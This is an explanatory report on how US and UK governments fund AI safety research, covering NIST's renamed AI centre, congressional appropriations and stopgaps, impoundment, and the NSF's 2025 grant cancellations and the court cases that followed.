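# Government Funding for AI Safety Research and Changes of Administration

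## How public money reaches AI safety research

Governments fund some of the research on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, through university grants, defence contracts and public institutes that test AI models. The money comes from ordinary public budgets, so whoever wins an election gains some control over it. Since 2024, the US and UK governments have cancelled, redirected or renamed parts of this funding, and restored some of it.

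One small American office shows how much can change while its funding stays the same. The office, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". A third name followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The office's web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST).

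The US centre (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House Science Committee hearing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), implies a base nearer $11 million. The centre's stated tasks have changed even though its funding stayed level. NIST now lists assessing rival countries' systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology, alongside tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It is less clear how much the daily work has changed. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two people familiar with the centre say that model testing has continued since the Biden years.

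### Three labels for the work

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure their dangers. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers meant it to pursue), robustness (keeping it reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (finding out what happens inside it) and evaluation. American agencies more often use the term "trustworthy AI", which is broader and also covers fairness, privacy, transparency and protection against deception. Defence ministries prefer "AI assurance", which means testing and evidence that a system is reliable and secure enough for its intended use.

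The boundaries between these labels matter when counting funding losses. Cancelling a grant to study how false stories spread online cuts trustworthy AI research but not AI safety research, whereas a project on whether a language model deceives its own users falls under both labels. Adding up every cancelled "trustworthy AI" grant would therefore overstate the damage to safety work, while searching for the word "safety" would miss evaluations now called security or assurance.

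NIST divides its own work in a similar way. According to the briefing that NIST (2026) gave its advisory committee in March, the Information Technology Laboratory measures trustworthiness and the US centre runs the security evaluations. The briefing also lists an instruction from the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk management framework, its guide for organisations that use AI. The instruction narrows the meaning of trustworthy AI but does not change tests for dangers such as help with chemical weapons.

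### From the president's request to a laboratory

Budget planning for the US centre begins well over a year before the money is spent. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the agency was handling three budgets in late March 2026: the 2026 spending plan was under review in the executive branch, the 2027 request was with the White House budget office, and work on 2028 was about to begin. (The US fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends.) A president who takes office in January therefore inherits one budget that is already being spent and another that is partly prepared.

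The first public step is the budget request, the president's yearly, non-binding proposal to Congress. The 2027 request, released in April 2026, would raise the centre's budget by about $16 million to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee.

Congress then acts in two separate ways, authorization and appropriation, and outsiders often mistake the first for the second. An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme and may name a sum for it, but it provides no money. One example is H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee's text would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and would authorize $20 million a year, according to FedScoop. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could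 yet say what the centre would require. Even an authorization of $100 million would not by itself give the centre any more money. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that under congressional rules an authorized sum limits how much Congress may later appropriate, and that Congress may leave the programme unfunded. Congress can also fund an activity that no current law authorizes.

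An appropriation is the law that provides the money, normally for a single year. Congress writes twelve such bills. One of them covers the Commerce and Justice departments, the space agency NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which is the main US funder of university computer science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a Senate draft of that bill totalling about $81 billion. A centre with $10 million accounts for roughly one part in eight thousand of that total, so few members of Congress will decide how to vote on the bill because of it.

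The law usually does not name items as small as the US centre's funding. Congress appropriates lump sums to large accounts, and the account that includes the centre contained $1.25 billion in 2026. Committees explain in written reports how they want an agency to divide such a sum. Agencies tend to comply, though Saturno and Lynch note that the reports are not binding unless the law incorporates their text.

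Congress has finished all its regular spending bills before the start of the fiscal year only four times since fiscal 1977, most recently for fiscal 1997. It usually finishes between December and May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* (2022). Until then, agencies run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps funding at last year's level and as a rule forbids them to start anything new. For fiscal 2027, Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a stopgap that runs to 11 December at largely 2026 levels, with none of the twelve bills through the Senate. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that by 3 December the White House budget office was preparing for another, to 31 March. If Congress agrees to that and makes no exception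 for the centre, any rise in the centre's funding will arrive with half the fiscal year gone, and the newly elected Democratic majorities will help decide it.

After Congress appropriates the money, the executive branch takes over again. The White House budget office approves a schedule, called an apportionment, for each agency to commit its money in stages. The agency draws up a spending plan. It can usually move money between activities within an account after notifying Congress, but it needs statutory authority to move money between accounts. These powers can influence which research loses money when Congress cuts a budget. In 2026 Congress cut NIST's research funding by about $13 million. Gates and Szakal report that the agency chose to protect emerging technologies, cybersecurity and a few other administration priorities, and to spread the cut across everything else.

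The US centre spends its money directly on salaries and computing time. Money for universities goes through one more stage. The NSF announces a competition, outside scientists review the proposals, and the agency's programme officers recommend which to fund. Some awards are paid all at once. Others, called continuing grants, are paid in yearly instalments, and each new instalment depends on satisfactory progress and on the NSF having the money. A professor who wins a four-year continuing grant receives the first year's funding and a statement that the NSF intends to fund the other three.

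### From the Treasury to a laboratory

Public money passes through fewer institutions in Britain. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets through 2028–29 and capital budgets through 2029–30. Parliament still approves the spending each year, but a government with a majority in the House of Commons gets the amount it requests. Most public money for AI safety research goes to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which distributes it by three routes.

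The AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff work for ministers, who can rewrite its remit. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its US counterpart. UK Research and Innovation, which funds most university research, is an arm's-length body that makes its own decisions within limits set by law and ministers. Ministers decide how much money it gets and may state priorities, but the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires them to take into account the principle that experts should judge individual proposals. The third route is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has its own statute and lets its programme directors choose which research to fund.

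British funding is probably steadier than American funding between elections, and a British laboratory director can plan further ahead. But ministers can reopen a multi-year settlement they have promised, and a new government can do so without facing anything like a hostile Congress. Uncertainty in Britain is concentrated around elections and spending reviews, whereas the American system produces constant small uncertainty but makes large legislated changes difficult.

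### Four points of political contact

Political decisions can affect the amount of research money that moves through these routes, its purpose, the choice of projects and the release of the money. Different people control each of these, and some can act much faster than others. From here on, "insulation" means any arrangement that makes it harder or slower for a new government to change one or more of the four.

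In the United States, Congress sets the amount, subject to the president's veto. In Britain, the Treasury and the cabinet set it. This power is the slowest to use. An American president who wants to abolish a programme through the budget must request the cut a year ahead, win votes in both chambers, and wait out any stopgap funding bills. The delay protects existing work but also holds back increases, which is why the US centre still receives what it got in 2024 even though Congress broadly agrees that it needs more.

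A minister or cabinet secretary can rename an institute and give it new tasks in a day, simply by announcement, unless a statute fixes its name and tasks. The order of September 2026 directs American agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by the next afternoon NIST's main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term. The order changed only the wording, and Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that it leaves existing grants and contracts as they were. Changes in leadership can happen as quickly and have a greater effect. In April 2026, Transformer reports, the White House removed the centre's newly chosen head four days into his tenure.

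Scientists and career officials normally choose which projects to fund. A government that changes only its priorities must wait for the next funding competition, so the research takes months to change and the results take years. Ending a project is much faster than choosing one. An American agency can terminate a grant by letter, as the NSF did many times in 2025. British ministers have no routine say over individual grants from UK Research and Innovation, but they do over the work of UK AISI.

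The last step is the release of money that Congress has already appropriated. The White House budget office and the agencies control this step, and they can stop funding immediately by not sending it. Withholding or delaying funds in this way is called impoundment, and the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits it (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). A president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a message and may hold the money for 45 days. He must then release it unless Congress has passed a law cancelling it. He may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as contingencies or greater efficiency, but not because he dislikes the policy. However, most appropriations lapse on 30 September if the agency has not committed them, so a president who sends his message in late August can hold the money until it expires. The Democrats due to lead the two appropriations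 committees in 2027 regard these "pocket rescissions" as violations of the act, according to Akin. Britain has no close equivalent to impoundment, because the same government proposes the spending and carries it out.

The fastest-acting powers therefore do not appear in a budget. Tracking appropriated dollars will reveal a change in the amount of funding but can miss the other three kinds of change.

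### What an interruption costs

Speed matters because research can't be stopped and restarted without loss. Suppose a government cancels a four-year, $1 million project after three years. It saves $250,000, but if the results were due in the fourth year, it also loses most of what the first $750,000 was meant to buy.

When funding is interrupted, people are the hardest part to replace. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government already struggles to recruit experts in AI testing because they can easily earn more in industry, FedScoop reports. An evaluator who leaves during a three-month freeze has little reason to come back when it ends. Universities admit doctoral students once a year and commit to supporting them for several years, so a professor who is unsure in the spring about next year's funding takes no new students, and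 the research group is still short a student four years later. Interruptions also leave gaps in long-term studies. A team that runs the same test on each new AI model cannot always collect the missing results later, because companies withdraw old models.

Ending a project is sometimes justified, because some research isn't making progress. A planned reduction wastes far less than a sudden one of the same size, because students can finish and teams can write up what they have. Sudden cuts also affect people whose grants survive. A researcher who has watched a colleague lose an award mid-project will reasonably propose something shorter and safer next time, or take a job in industry.

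## Presidents' budget requests and what Congress passed

President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused for fiscal 2026. It had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by early December 2026, though both chambers' drafts give the agency far more than he requested. He has treated AI differently from most of science. In his 2027 request for NIST, the US centre's work on AI models was the only activity that would grow.

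The table compares budget requests with what Congress enacted. Fiscal 2025 is only a baseline, because Trump did not write that year's request. Each percentage compares an amount with what Congress enacted for the previous year. Earmarks, which are funds that members of Congress assign to named local projects, can make an agency's own budget look much larger than it is. Dashes mark cells without a comparable figure.

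| Fiscal year | NSF | NIST, with earmarks | NIST laboratories, without earmarks | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $9.06 billion | $1,157 million | $857 million | $10 million |
| 2026, requested | $3.9 billion (−57%) | – | about $757 million (−12%) | – |
| 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion (−3%) | $1,847 million (+60%) | $844 million (−2%) | $10–11 million |
| 2027, requested | $3.96 billion (−55%) | $854 million (−54%) | $729 million (−14%) | $27–28 million (about +150%) |
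| 2027, House bill | $7.0 billion (−20%) | $1,300 million (−30%) | $725 million (−14%) | – |
| 2027, Senate draft | $8.8 billion (+1%) | about $1,100 million | – | – |

The NSF had $9.06 billion in 2025, according to figures George Mason University compiled. Higher Ed Dive's *Senate advances bills rejecting Trump’s efforts to slash research funding* puts the 2026 request at $3.9 billion, a cut of about 57%. Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President’s Budget Request* puts the 2027 request at $3.96 billion, a cut of 54.7%. The 2027 percentage is smaller mainly because Congress had lowered the base to $8.75 billion, and measured against 2025 funding the cut is 56%.

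NIST's totals are more misleading because they include earmarks. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported that lawmakers had rejected the proposed cuts for 2026 and increased research funding. But Gates and Szakal, NIST's budget and policy directors, show that earmarks made up $663 million of the agency's $1.847 billion. Without them, NIST's total rose by 2% and funding for its laboratories fell by nearly 2%. Trump had requested even less. Federal Budget IQ's comparison implies a request of about $757 million for the research account, while a Senate Appropriations Committee summary describes a deeper proposed cut of $150 million.

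Excluding earmarks, the House bill for 2027 gives NIST $171 million more than Trump requested, but slightly less than he requested for its laboratories. The bill instead restores $175 million for a programme that helps smaller manufacturers, which Trump wanted to abolish. The Senate draft gives NIST $1.1 billion, which is also a cut, whether or not that figure includes earmarks.

The House Appropriations Committee adopted its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The bill would cut the NSF by $1.75 billion, according to *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward With Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*. The Senate's figure of $8.8 billion is more provisional. It comes from a Republican summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The Senate Appropriations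 Committee (2026) labelled the accompanying bill, dated 12 November, a draft in preparation for a committee vote.

### AI money inside a smaller NSF

The White House promised to maintain research funding for AI and quantum science at key agencies when it released its 2026 budget request. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) noted that flat funding is a cut after inflation.

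According to the NSF's table for that request, its AI research funding would have risen slightly, from $636 million in 2024 to $655 million in 2026, in an agency that would have had only $3.9 billion altogether. Within the AI total, however, the computer science directorate's share would have fallen by 17%, from $342 million to $285 million, while biology's would have risen from $20 million to $50 million and the geosciences' from $2 million to $24 million. Computer scientists do most of the work on robustness and interpretability, whereas biologists and geologists are more likely to use AI as a tool, so funding for safety research could fall even when total AI funding is protected. The NSF adds that these sums may overlap with other topics, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its exact size.

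The 2027 request would more than halve the account that pays for NSF research grants, to $3.4 billion. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and quantum science as the agency's two "frontier initiatives". NSF's secure-computing programme, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, has no section of its own among the agency-wide investments. That leaves it more exposed to cuts than AI, because money reserved for named priorities has to come from other programmes.

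Trump also proposed to end funding for the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. A year earlier, his administration had asked to raise the directorate's AI research funding from $12.4 million to $15 million. CNSF (2026), a coalition that lobbies for NSF funding, objects that the directorate is central to developing AI, but its share of the NSF's AI money, about 2% in 2024, does not support that claim. Closing the directorate would probably do little harm to technical work on alignment. It would do more harm to research on trustworthy AI, such as studies of when people rely too much on a machine's advice. Researchers in the social sciences would also struggle to find another public funder, because the NSF is a major source of federal support for university social science (Congressional Research Service, *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*).

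The NSF could close its social science directorate even if Congress rejected the proposed cut. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* notes that the directorate has no appropriation of its own and draws on the same account as most of the NSF's other directorates. To be sure of saving the directorate, Congress would have to forbid its closure as well as fully fund that account.

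### The US centre's increase

The administration asked for more AI safety work at NIST, but described it in terms of security and competition. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise the agency's AI funding from $56 million to $73 million and give the whole increase to the centre. Quantum science would lose 32% of its budget and biotechnology 35%, yet Gates and Szakal list both among the investments that NIST would "protect".

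NIST has published two figures for the centre's new budget. Budget officials Gates and Szakal give a rise from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, while the budget submission gives a total of $27 million. The difference is an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million for the AI line. Gates and Szakal count it as part of the centre's increase, but the submission adds it to the base first.

According to the submission, about $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 posts, including two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. With the increase, it expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year by 2029 instead of five. The centre would get two and a half times its present budget and at first publish twice as many reports. The number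 of reports is a crude measure of output, though, since one thorough evaluation can be worth more than several quick ones.

The same document applies a new government-wide rule that bars researchers from spending federal grant money on journal subscriptions. They also may not spend it on publishing results unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. NIST says the rule is meant to keep taxpayers from paying several times for the same research. But it would also give officials a say in which findings researchers can publish with grant money, regardless of the grant's size.

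### A floor for AI research and a ceiling for the centre

For 2026, Congress gave its instructions on NIST's AI money in a joint explanatory statement, the document in which House and Senate negotiators explain a spending law. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement specifies "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the US centre.

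"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST can follow the instruction by spending $60 million on AI but not by spending $50 million. "Up to" sets only a maximum, which allows NIST to give the centre $10 million, $4 million or nothing. An administration that wanted to shrink the centre could therefore have done so while following the statement. Together, the two phrases reserve at least $45 million for NIST's other AI research, so in 2026 Congress protected the older laboratories better than it protected the centre.

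NIST's accounts show $56 million for AI and $11 million for the centre in 2026, each $1 million above the figure in the statement. The extra money complies with the statement where the figure is a minimum, but not where it is a maximum. However, a gap this small may be due to bookkeeping, and the statement, like a committee report, is only guidance.

### Why both parties restored the money

The House passed the 2026 package on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the research was necessary to keep the country competitive. Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, said Trump's cuts would let competitors "do laps around us".

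The size of the budget also suited both parties. The NSF's allocation was slightly lower than in 2025 and more than twice what Trump had requested. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Murray, in her summary, celebrated the rejection of "draconian" cuts, while Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House committee, presented the package as support for Trump's spending agenda.

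Local interests probably helped. AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineering, counts 1,621 colleges, universities and other institutions that received NSF money in 2025, and NIST's earmarks funded projects in individual members' states or districts. Murray also had a constitutional motive. According to MeriTalk, she said the bills would help ensure that Congress, not Trump or his budget director, Russell Vought, decides how to spend taxpayers' money.

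These motives concern science, competition and the powers of Congress. AI safety research gained mostly because its funding comes from the same accounts. The closest thing to a specific argument for safety research was an instruction that NIST evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, which was also about competition.

The two parties start from different positions. Republicans wrote the House's 2027 bill without Democratic support. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill for Federal Science Agencies* notes that, as in the year before, the House committee cut science agencies by less than Trump wanted. Negotiators restored the money the House committee had cut for 2026, partly because a spending bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Republicans have. If the Senate dropped that threshold, a majority party could pass something much closer to the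 House bill.

### The 2027 bills and the December deadline

None of the 2027 spending bills had become law by 30 November 2026, and the current stopgap was due to end on 11 December, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure on 3 December for a bill that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. Negotiators had not yet reached a deal and were arguing about the war with Iran and military spending. When AI researchers learn their budget therefore depends on a dispute unrelated to their work.

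Most of those involved expect to postpone the full-year decision again. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expects stopgap funding until February or March. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, prefers February, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. If Congress does not reach an agreement, agencies will face their third funding lapse this year.

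A stopgap at 2026 levels would help the NSF and hold back the US centre. The NSF would keep spending at a rate of $8.75 billion a year, well above both the request and the House bill. The centre would have about $5.5 million for the six months to 31 March, compared with the $14 million implied by the request. NIST's hiring plan assumes that the 34 new posts will be filled for about three-quarters of the first year. If the money comes in April, the centre can fill them for half the year at most. NIST can carry research money over into the next year, so it could still use a late increase, but the centre would have fewer evaluators to test the models that companies release in the winter.

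Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a stopgap. Akin reports that the White House has asked for several, including $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines. Neither Akin nor CBS News mentions a request for the centre.

### Does Congress steady the funding?

For fiscal year 2026, Trump sought to cut the science agencies in the Commerce, Justice, Science spending bill by 33%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Congress enacted $33.2 billion for them, about 2% less than in 2025, according to the service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. But a single completed year is weak evidence that Congress generally rejects cuts this large, and Congress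 didn't reach its decision until nearly four months into the fiscal year.

A steady appropriation also doesn't guarantee steady spending. In 2025, with $9.06 billion available, the NSF made 8,377 awards, which AIMBE describes as a 21% decrease. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that money went unspent, because an agency that pays more of its grants in full at the start will make fewer awards from the same sum. Either way, fewer awards reduce a professor's chance of winning a first grant.

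Congress gave NIST $51.0 million for AI in 2025, but the agency had committed only $38.2 million of it, or 75%, by the end of the year. It had committed about 97% of its funding in each of two other areas, quantum science and biotechnology. Vacancies do not explain the difference, because NIST had filled a similar share of posts in all three areas. It planned to commit $70 million for AI in 2026, more than that year's $56 million appropriation, so most of the shortfall looks like a delay. The appropriation alone would not have shown this delay, which may not have had a political cause.

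Congress has tried to control how agencies spend the money it approves. MeriTalk reports that the 2026 legislation requires agencies to get congressional approval before they shift money to eliminate a programme, or cut more than 5% of a programme's staff or funding. Even so, in April 2026 CNSF urged Congress to check that the NSF would commit all of that year's money and spend it as directed. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that negotiators have not yet settled the funding amounts or the protective wording for 2027.

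## The cancellation of research grants in 2025

In the spring of 2025, months before Congress settled the 2026 budget, the NSF cancelled more than 1,700 grants, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity* (2025). About two-thirds came from the directorates for science education and social science, and few of the known cases concern AI safety research. But the NSF did not need a new law to cancel them, and it could use the same procedure to cancel a grant on any subject.

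### From executive orders to form letters

On 20 and 21 January 2025, his first two days in office, Trump signed orders against programmes for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). According to *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on the cancellations, the orders required agencies to list everyone who had received federal money for DEI or "environmental justice" since January 2021, and required the White House budget office to remove references to DEI, including from grants. The NSF later cited a separate order on free speech as its reason for ending research on misinformation.

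The administration first tried to freeze payments on the NSF's existing grants. Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, report that a temporary restraining order lifted the freeze and barred the NSF from ending active awards to comply with Trump's orders. When the cancellations began in April, the agency cited its own priorities and said it was not violating the court's order.

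The NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, announced those priorities on 18 April, and cancellation notices went out the same day. According to NSF (2025), efforts to bring more people into science "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". The agency also said it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech.

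Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, had been at the NSF since 14 April. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* cites several people who said DOGE was behind the cancellations; the NSF declined to comment. Panchanathan resigned on 24 April, according to *NSF Continues Grant Terminations; Director Resigns* (Seger, 2025). A larger round followed the next day. The College Fix's *NSF projects cut by DOGE include dance-making in physics, computer science sister*, drawing on an independent tracker's data, counts 701 cancellations dated 25 April.

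Casey Fiesler, who teaches information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, learned late on Good Friday that the NSF had cancelled her grant for research on AI literacy, more than a year before it was due to end. She had three NSF grants and had thought this one was "totally safe". The NSF gave her no explanation, and she guessed that the reason was the word "misinformation" in the project's summary. Five days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order to promote AI education for young people. The Hechinger Report found at least two studies on improving AI education among the cancelled grants.

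Myers (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* that a team at the Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant to design a tool for detecting AI-fabricated videos and photos. By then the NSF was announcing new cancellations every Friday.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals of cancelled grants range from the 402 that DOGE announced on the first day to the "nearly 2,000" in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants* (2026). Most of the difference arose because the NSF kept cancelling grants. *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* (Zhang, 2025) used a list from the agency's union representative that covers only the week to 25 April. The *NSF Summary* table from Grant Witness, an independent tracker, is undated.

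| Cancellations up to | Grants | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2025 | 402 | $233 million in "savings" | DOGE, in Miller and Zimmer |
| Week of 21 April 2025 | about 430 | $328 million | Nextgov/FCW |
| 25 April 2025 | over 1,000 | – | Zhang |
| Mid-May 2025 | over 1,400 | over $1 billion | Myers |
| 21 May 2025 | over 1,700 | – | AERA |
| May 2026 | nearly 2,000 | – | Los Angeles Times |
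| Undated | 1,043 | $616 million | Grant Witness (sum of its rows) |

Nextgov/FCW's total is $95 million higher than DOGE's, the other of the two earliest money totals, and covers 28 more grants. At DOGE's average of about $580,000 a grant, those 28 would add only $16 million, so the difference in dates does not explain the gap. DOGE probably counted only unspent money, which is all that a cancellation can save, while Nextgov/FCW's total probably includes the full awards. A few very large grants among the extra 28 could also account for part of the gap.

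Zhang's count also includes collaborative grants to several institutions, so a project shared by three universities can appear three times. AERA's count includes nearly 200 grants that the government ended as part of a wider action against Harvard.

The Grant Witness total is lower than Myers's count of over 1,400, and the reason is unclear. Myers took that count from a list by two researchers, one of whom, Noam Ross, writes for Grant Witness. The Grant Witness table may be a snapshot from late April 2025, or it may leave out grants that the NSF later restored. Grant Witness does not specify whether "total value" means full awards or unspent money.

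### How much of it was AI safety research

No one appears to have published a count of the AI safety grants among the cancellations. Grant Witness sorts the cancelled grants by directorate and has no category for AI safety. Its table lists 85 computer science grants worth $44.6 million, about 8% of the grants and 7% of the money. Science education accounts for 417 grants and more than half of the money.

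*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that the NSF spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024. The cancelled computer science grants therefore equal about 4% or 5% of one year's spending. They are a smaller share of all the computing grants then running, because most grants last several years. If the table is an early snapshot, the final share was higher.

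These figures show that computer science lost much less than education did, but they don't measure how much AI safety research stopped, because they group projects by the directorate that funded them rather than by subject. The computing directorate also funds work unrelated to AI. A study of how people respond to AI advice, meanwhile, might belong to social science, so the $44.6 million is not a reliable upper limit on the AI safety funding lost.

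The named cases all fit under "trustworthy AI" or close to it. Rochester's detector belongs with research on misinformation, although it is also a technical tool against the misuse of AI. Fiesler's was an education project. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research, AI literacy* mentions a computer scientist who was doing fairness research on how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. The NSF also withdrew two grants for GenderMag, a project on inclusive software.

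None of the AI projects named in this coverage was about alignment, interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities. The closest topic was the protection of cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control), one of several covered by a group of nearly two dozen cancelled projects that Nextgov/FCW describes. Reporters choose cases that their readers will recognise, so this is only weak evidence that technical safety research escaped cancellation. It does fit with the NSF choosing which grants to cancel partly by keyword.

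A technical project could still lose its funding by accident. The researchers' lawyers found that the NSF had ended a biology grant called "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity", according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies on UC* (2026). A machine-learning proposal to increase the "diversity" of training data would run the same risk. When the government cancels a whole university's grants, as it did at Harvard, projects lose their funding regardless of subject.

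### Ending a grant without alleging a fault

The NSF's standard award conditions include a section on termination. The agency wrote in its letters that the projects "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities". It treated this as sufficient grounds for termination and did not accuse these researchers of breaking any rule.

According to Nextgov/FCW's sources, the NSF normally looks for evidence that a project has broken its terms before ending it, and the researcher can appeal. In 2025 the agency reasoned that researchers had no right of appeal because it alleged no fault and there was therefore nothing to dispute. Myers notes that this contradicted the NSF's own policies. Universities could claim only what they had spent before the termination date, and they had 30 days to send an itemised account.

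Lawyers for researchers at the University of California argued in court that if a change of priorities is enough to end a grant, a four-year award is secure only until the next change of president, CalMatters reports. They said that researchers who have won a grant should be able to finish the work, whichever administration awarded it. The Justice Department replied that the government may stop paying for research it no longer wants, and that the researchers remain free to look for private money. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case, found that the researchers had little chance of replacing the funds.

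### The government's reasons and the researchers' replies

The NSF defended the cancellations on grounds of free speech, equal treatment and cost. Officials contend that research on misinformation led to the censorship of conservative Americans online. Myers reports that there is no evidence that any of the cancelled studies did so. The researchers say officials are confusing academic study with social media companies' decisions to remove posts.

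The free-speech argument would have some force against a project designed to help companies take down lawful posts, but it is harder to apply to research on AI literacy. It also doesn't explain why Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado, lost a grant for research on evading internet censorship in China. He suspects that officials saw the word "censorship" and assumed it referred to them.

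The NSF said its money should create opportunities for all Americans, not for particular groups. A new government can reasonably hold that view, and some of the cancelled projects focused on women or on Black and Latino students. But Congress has passed laws directing the NSF to widen participation in science. Sixteen states relied on those laws when they sued the agency in May 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive's *16 states sue National Science Foundation over wide-reaching research cuts*. The states argued that a president who dislikes the policy has to ask Congress to change it.

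The argument that the cancellations saved money is weaker than DOGE's $233 million figure suggests, because many of the projects were already partly complete. In July 2026 the NSF and four other agencies conceded in court papers that they had not moved the money to other grant programmes, according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a summary by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the researchers' law firms. This saves money in the short run, but Congress had provided that money for research.

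### The University of California case

Six University of California researchers sued on 4 June 2025 on behalf of colleagues across the university. On 23 June Judge Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore the grants while the case continued. Her main reasons were that the agencies had probably acted arbitrarily by sending form letters that did not discuss the individual projects, and had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing researchers for their views.

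The NSF restored 114 awards by 30 June. It kept their original end dates, so researchers had to apply for an extension if they wanted the lost months back. CalMatters reports that the University of California eventually recovered almost all of the more than $900 million in grants it lost across all agencies between January and July 2025. Lin's order applied only to University of California researchers, so it did not help Fiesler in Colorado or the team in Rochester.

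On 21 August 2025 the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. In a dispute over cancelled health research grants, it held that ordinary federal courts probably cannot hear claims that amount to enforcing payment under a grant. Those claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to reinstate a grant, and the money may come too late to keep a research group together. But the Supreme Court left in place a lower court's ruling against the policies behind the cancellations, so researchers can still challenge a policy in the ordinary courts.

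The Ninth Circuit applied that decision in May 2026. It reversed the part of Lin's order that relied on the form letters and upheld the part that relied on the First Amendment. The judges accepted that the government may choose which programmes to fund and may close a programme, but held that it may not single out grants within a programme because it dislikes the views expressed in them. They considered "DEI" and "environmental justice" to be viewpoints, not neutral topics. The court rejected the government's argument that this rule does not apply to competitive grants.

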